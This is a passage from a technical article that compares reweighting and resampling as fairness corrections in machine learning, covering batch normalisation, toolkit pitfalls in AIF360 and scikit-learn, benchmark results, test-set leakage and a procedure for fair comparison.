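Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the current batch's mean from each input value and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Resampling affects that mean and standard deviation by changing which examples are in the batch, but a weight in the loss does not, because the layer runs before the loss is computed.

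Suppose a value inside a network with batch normalisation averages 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. In large batches from 90/10 data, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so a typical minority member gets a normalised value of 1.54 and a typical majority member gets −0.17. In batches with equal numbers from both groups, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the same two people get 0.71 and −0.71. The next layer therefore receives different inputs, and the network fails the repetition test even if every step uses all the data.

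The practical effect may be small, because the layer also learns a scale and a shift, which can cancel out any constant difference in the normalisation. Both methods can therefore reach the same final model. They take different training steps, though, and may produce different models when training uses penalties or early stopping.

At prediction time, a batch normalisation layer uses running averages of the means and variances from training. After resampling, these averages describe the target distribution, not the people the model will be applied to. This is not an error in itself, because the rest of the network learned with similar values. But updating the averages later with real, uncorrected data will shift the model's predictions. Layer normalisation avoids the issue because it uses only the values within a single example.

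### From a fairness toolkit to the learner

The reweighing step in AIF360 stores instance weights with the data set, and the user has to pass them to the learner during training. If the user passes only the features and labels, the learner trains an uncorrected model without warning. AIF360's ReweighingMeta wrapper computes the weights and trains a scikit-learn learner with them in one step. It raises an error if the learner doesn't accept weights.

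AIF360's fairness measures can hide a failure to pass the weights to the learner, because the measures use the instance weights too. Reweighing makes the gap in good outcomes zero on the training data before anyone trains a model, so a zero there doesn't show that the learner received the weights.

In the R package fairmodels, `reweight` returns one weight per row, and `resample` returns the row numbers of a resampled data set. The `resample` function selects rows either at random within each cell or by Preferential Sampling, which also requires a predicted probability for each person.

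Having both makes it easy to apply the correction twice. If someone resamples the ten applicants and also passes the weights to the learner, the three hired men have a total weight of 2.25 and the two copies of the rejected man have a total weight of 4. The weighted hiring rate is then 36% for men and 77% for women, so the original gap of 40 percentage points in favour of men becomes a 41-point gap in favour of women. Using PyTorch's sampler with a weighted loss causes the same problem.

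A less obvious version involves scikit-learn's "balanced" class weights, which give both labels the same total weight. scikit-learn multiplies these by any example weights the user supplies. For the ten applicants, the balanced weights are 0.83 for a hired person and 1.25 for a rejected one. Multiplied by reweighing's weights, they give every cell a total of 2.5, so the weighted hiring rate is 50% for both sexes, which is FairBalance's target. The same happens with any data, because reweighing gives a cell the share P(s) × P(c) and balancing divides this by 2P(c), leaving P(s)/2. A user who combines reweighing with balanced class weights therefore gets FairBalance's shifted cut-offs, perhaps unintentionally.

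### Weights lost in a pipeline

A pipeline chains several steps, such as rescaling the variables and then fitting a classifier. *SLEP006* (Nothman, Jalali and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in the original design, the user has to address the weights to a particular step. If the classifier's step is called `clf`, the weights go in as `clf__sample_weight`. Only that step receives them, so the rescaling step still uses unweighted means and standard deviations, whereas it would use the corrected ones if the user had resampled the data first. As with batch normalisation, a pipeline can therefore fail the repetition test even if each of its steps would pass alone. This matters mostly for penalised models, because the penalty depends on the scale of the variables.

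In a newer system, metadata routing, each component has a setting for whether it receives weights. The system is off by default and still experimental, according to scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* guide. When it is on, scikit-learn withholds weights from any component set not to receive them, without raising an error. Before version 1.3, scikit-learn had no single way to pass weights to components such as a scoring function inside an automatic search for the best settings. *The Error in the Comparator* (2019) criticized cross-validation for using weights in training but not in validation.

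Some faults are easy to notice. Until version 1.8, with routing turned on, passing weights to a pipeline inside such a search caused an error. Others need a deliberate check, and three are quick:

- Train the model with and without the weights, using the same random seed. If all the predicted probabilities are identical to the last digit, the learner almost certainly never received the weights.
- Set some rows' weights to zero, train the model, then reverse the labels of those rows and train it again with the same seed. If the weights arrive, the predictions should not change. (A learner that uses the labels to split off its own validation data is an exception.)
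- In scikit-learn 1.9 or later, pass a weight of zero for every row. Any learner that supports weights now refuses to train on these, so if the pipeline trains normally, the weights were lost on the way.

The second check is the most informative about the classifier itself. In the third check, the error may come from an earlier step that received the weights when the classifier did not.

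## What do side-by-side experiments show, and how should one be run?

When reweighting and resampling have the same target, they usually perform about equally well, and neither is consistently better. Many of the differences between them are no larger than the noise in the experiment. Others come from something else that changed along with the method, such as the length of training or the choice of which people's records to copy.

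### Five learners on census data

Kamiran and Calders ran an early direct comparison using incomes from the US census, occupations from the Dutch census and violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. On each data set they trained a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1, 3 and 7 neighbours, all with default settings. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They corrected only the nine training parts.

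Kamiran and Calders compare reweighing and Uniform Sampling, which have the same target, only in plots without error bars. Both methods reduced discrimination, and the paper describes them together as reasonable but not as good as massaging. It also remarks that reweighing kept accuracy high. Small differences between the two methods would mean little, because the plots pool the predictions from all ten folds into one score and don't show how much the result would change with another random draw.

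The figures they do state are for Preferential Sampling. With the decision tree on US incomes, it cut the gap in positive predictions between men and women from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. One of their theorems provides a yardstick for this. Suppose someone instead changes the tree's predictions at random within each sex, keeping the overall rate of positive predictions the same. The smallest expected loss of accuracy is then

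2 × (2 × accuracy − 1) × (share of women) × (share of men) × (reduction in the gap)

which is 2 × 0.721 × 0.332 × 0.668 × 0.132, or 4.2 percentage points. Preferential Sampling lost less than half of that.

This is a good result, but it does not show that sampling is better than weighting, because Preferential Sampling chooses borderline people and so gives people different weights than reweighing does. To test whether sampling itself or the choice of people is responsible, one could train the tree on the original data, using each person's number of copies as a weight. If that tree did equally well, the choice of people would explain the result.

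The learner also affected the results. With a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier that had no access to sex at prediction time, Preferential Sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. In a separate test of massaging, both accuracy and discrimination rose as the number of neighbours increased from 1 to 19. Results from a single learner may therefore not hold for others.

### Twelve data sets with separate tuning

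Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets, including plain resampling and plain reweighting. For each method and data set, they tried 16 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They then trained with the best combination three times, using different random seeds. Resampling and reweighting ran for the same number of steps on each data set, for example 5,000 on Waterbirds and 30,000 on CelebA. The networks were mostly pretrained image and text models that are small by current standards.

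Each method had two targets: equal classes, for when the groups are unknown, and equal cells, for when they are known. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) and its standard deviation over the three runs. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. ImageNetBG has objects on mismatched backgrounds, and NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six settings. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain chest X-rays, with patients grouped by race and sex.

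| Data set | Equal classes, resampling | Equal classes, weights | Equal cells, resampling | Equal cells, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 71.9 ± 0.6 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 86.9 ± 0.7 |
| CelebA | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 87.4 ± 0.8 | 89.7 ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 59.3 ± 1.1 | 73.3 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 0.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 1.9 | 72.3 ± 0.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
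| MetaShift | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 85.6 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.4 |
| ImageNetBG | 77.7 ± 1.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 81.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.9 |
| NICO++ | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 0.0 | 40.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 1.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 67.5 ± 0.3 | 67.0 ± 0.4 | 71.9 ± 0.2 | 71.6 ± 0.3 |
| CheXpert | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 73.7 ± 1.0 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 75.7 ± 0.1 |

The table omits three data sets because their figures in the summary of the equal-cell results do not match the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results.

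With equal classes, resampling averages 67.0% and weighting 65.6%. With equal cells, resampling averages 73.8% and weighting 74.9%, but the two averages are identical if Waterbirds is excluded. The resampling figure for Waterbirds looks unusually low. Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% on that dataset by oversampling to equal cells, so something in the training set-up is a more likely cause than resampling itself.

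Changing the target had a much larger effect than changing the method. On CelebA, moving from equal classes to equal cells raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points with resampling and by 20 with weights. Some of that gain is artificial, because Yang and colleagues picked the models for the equal-cell results by how well they did on the test set. They did this for both methods, so it should not favour either one much.

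The standard deviations understate the noise. ImageNetBG and a twelfth data set, Living17, each have the same number of training images in every class, so every class weight is 1 and weighting is the same as no correction. The figures for weighting and no correction are identical to the last decimal. Resampling has nothing to correct either, yet on Living17 it scored 31.4 ± 0.6 against 27.7 ± 1.1 for weighting (apparently average accuracies). The standard deviations come from three runs that differ only in their seed, so they leave out the luck involved in choosing the best of 16 settings. A gap of three or four points elsewhere in the table could arise in the same way.

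The side effects of the two methods were also very similar. The next table gives results for equal cells on two of the data sets about people. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, and the table shows it for the class where it is lower.

| | No correction | Resampling | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| CelebA, lower precision | 76.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
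| CelebA, calibration error | 3.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| CheXpert, worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| CheXpert, lower precision | 37.6% | 28.4% | 28.2% |
| CheXpert, calibration error | 8.6% | 20.1% | 20.9% |

Both methods more than doubled the calibration error and reduced precision by about the same amount, as one would expect with a shared target.

The benchmark also compares two versions of last-layer retraining, one with balanced sampling and the other with weights. With equal cells, both reached 87.2% on CelebA. They reached 71.1% and 71.0% on CivilComments, and were within 1.7 points of each other on eight of the nine data sets in the first table. This close agreement is unsurprising because the last layer alone is a logistic regression, and its loss doesn't have several separate minima where training could end up.

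The exception is NICO++, where sampling reached 43.3% and weights 23.3%. NICO++ has up to 360 cells with only about 50 test images each, so one image changes a cell's accuracy by two points, and the lowest accuracy among so many cells is very noisy. Some cells also have no training images, which neither method can fix.

### Benchmarks with only one of the two methods

Many fairness benchmarks can't compare reweighting with resampling because they leave out one of the two. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten medical image datasets, from chest X-rays to brain scans. Their 11 algorithms include resampling but not reweighting with fixed weights. The closest alternative raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss during training, so its target keeps changing. No algorithm did significantly better than ordinary training.

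We can't learn much about reweighing from that result either. Zong and colleagues resample to make the groups equally common, which leaves the share of ill patients within each group unchanged, whereas reweighing changes that share. Their main measure, AUC, also wouldn't capture most of reweighing's effect, because that effect is mostly an equal shift in log-odds across a whole group, which doesn't change the ranking within the group.

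*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a framework built on AIF360 for testing corrections to tabular data. It has the opposite gap, since it tests reweighing but no resampling method. The three other methods it compares alter people's characteristics or labels, or replace the characteristics with a new representation. For a logistic regression on the Adult data, reweighing brought most of the fairness measures closer to equality across a range of cut-offs, with similar balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates). Resampling to the same cell shares might have done just as well. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary across seeds, so even with a resampling method added, a small advantage for one method would be hard to interpret.

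Adding a resampling method to FairPrep would create a further problem, because FairPrep corrects the whole data set before splitting it into training and test data. This order matters a great deal for resampling but does little harm for reweighing. On the Adult data set, computing the weight of high-income women from a 70% training split alone would typically change it by less than 2%.

### Copies in the test data

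Resampling the data before splitting it can put copies of the same person's record in both the training and test sets. A model that has memorised the record then predicts the test copy correctly without having learned anything that applies to new people.

Suppose there are 1,000 people with different characteristics, and a coin toss decides each person's label. No model can expect to be right about more than 50% of new people. Someone draws 1,000 rows with replacement, then randomly assigns 800 of them to training and 200 to testing. The chance that the person in a given test row also appears in the training data is

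1 − (1 − 1/1,000)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.55

A nearest-neighbour classifier with one neighbour finds the copy and gives the right answer. For the other 45% of test rows it is right half the time, so its measured accuracy is

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.775

The model has learned nothing, but it appears to be right 78% of the time. Weighting the same data creates no copies, so a comparison would falsely show resampling ahead by about 28 points.

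Leakage also distorts comparisons between groups, because the cells with the largest weights have the most copies. If a cell's weight is w and 80% of the rows go to training, the chance that a test row has a copy there is about 1 − e^(−0.8w). With Uniform Sampling on Adult, this is 83% for the high-income women, whose weight is 2.19, and 47% for the high-income men, whose weight is 0.79. Take a model that memorises its training data and correctly identifies 50% of new high-income women and 65% of new high-income men. Its measured rates would be

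women: 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.50 = 0.91

men: 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.65 = 0.81

A real gap of 15 points in favour of men would look like a gap of 10 points in favour of women.

The error is smaller for models that can't memorise their training data. A logistic regression with a dozen variables and thousands of rows would have almost none, while deep trees, large networks and nearest-neighbour methods are the most susceptible. Methods that create artificial records by interpolating between real ones have a similar problem, because an artificial record in the training data may be nearly identical to a real one in the test data.

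### Steps for a fair comparison

1. Split the data before doing anything else. Compute the weights and draw the samples from the training part alone. With cross-validation, repeat this in every fold, as Kamiran and Calders did. The validation data used for tuning and early stopping also need to be separate before resampling, and so does the training data for any model that scores people for Preferential Sampling.

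2. Give both methods one target. Calculate a single set of weights and use it both in the loss and as drawing probabilities. Two extra models help to explain any difference. The first trains on the original rows with each person's number of copies in the sample as the weight. Comparing it with the ordinary weighted model shows the effect of the random draw, and comparing it with the resampled model shows the effect of the software and the training procedure. The second repeats the whole resampling procedure with every weight set to 1. Its difference from an uncorrected model shows how large a gap can appear when there is nothing to correct, as on Living17.

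3. Tune each method separately, with the same number of trials. Weighting may need a lower learning rate. If the largest weight is 6, the search should include rates at least six times lower than the ones that work for resampling. The rule for choosing the final model should also be the same for both. Across the 12 data sets in Yang and colleagues, choosing the model with the best overall accuracy cost an average of 10.2 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class cost only 2.4. Both figures are larger than the average difference between resampling and weighting.

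4. Match the number of updates and the batch size, not the number of epochs. On Adult, oversampling the high earners until both labels are equally common would give the resampled model 52% more training in the same number of epochs.

5. Repeat the experiment over several splits, seeds and draws, using the same splits for both methods. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between independent runs, three runs of each method give a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference. Reducing that to 0.5 points takes 18 runs of each. The draws need their own repetitions. With five samples and four seeds per sample, the variance between the five averages is expected to be

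   (variance from the draw) + (variance from the seed) / 4

The variation within each sample gives the second term, and the rest is the effect of the draw. An ordinary weighted logistic regression has no seed or draw, so its results vary only with the splits.

6. Score both models on unaltered test data, without weights. Evaluated with reweighing's weights, even a model that reproduces the employer's decisions about the ten job applicants perfectly would show no gap in hiring rates.

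7. Report the true positive and false positive rates for each group, and not only the gap between them, since a gap can shrink because one group does worse. The report should also say how many people are behind each figure. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test data as in its training data, there are about 170 of them. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is then 2.5 points, and no number of seeds reduces it because every run uses the same photographs.

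Harm to a minority can be easy to miss in a small test set. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the 6.1-point rise in the minority's false negative rate means only about five more missed cases per test set of 3,000 people, which someone with a single data set of that size could easily attribute to chance.
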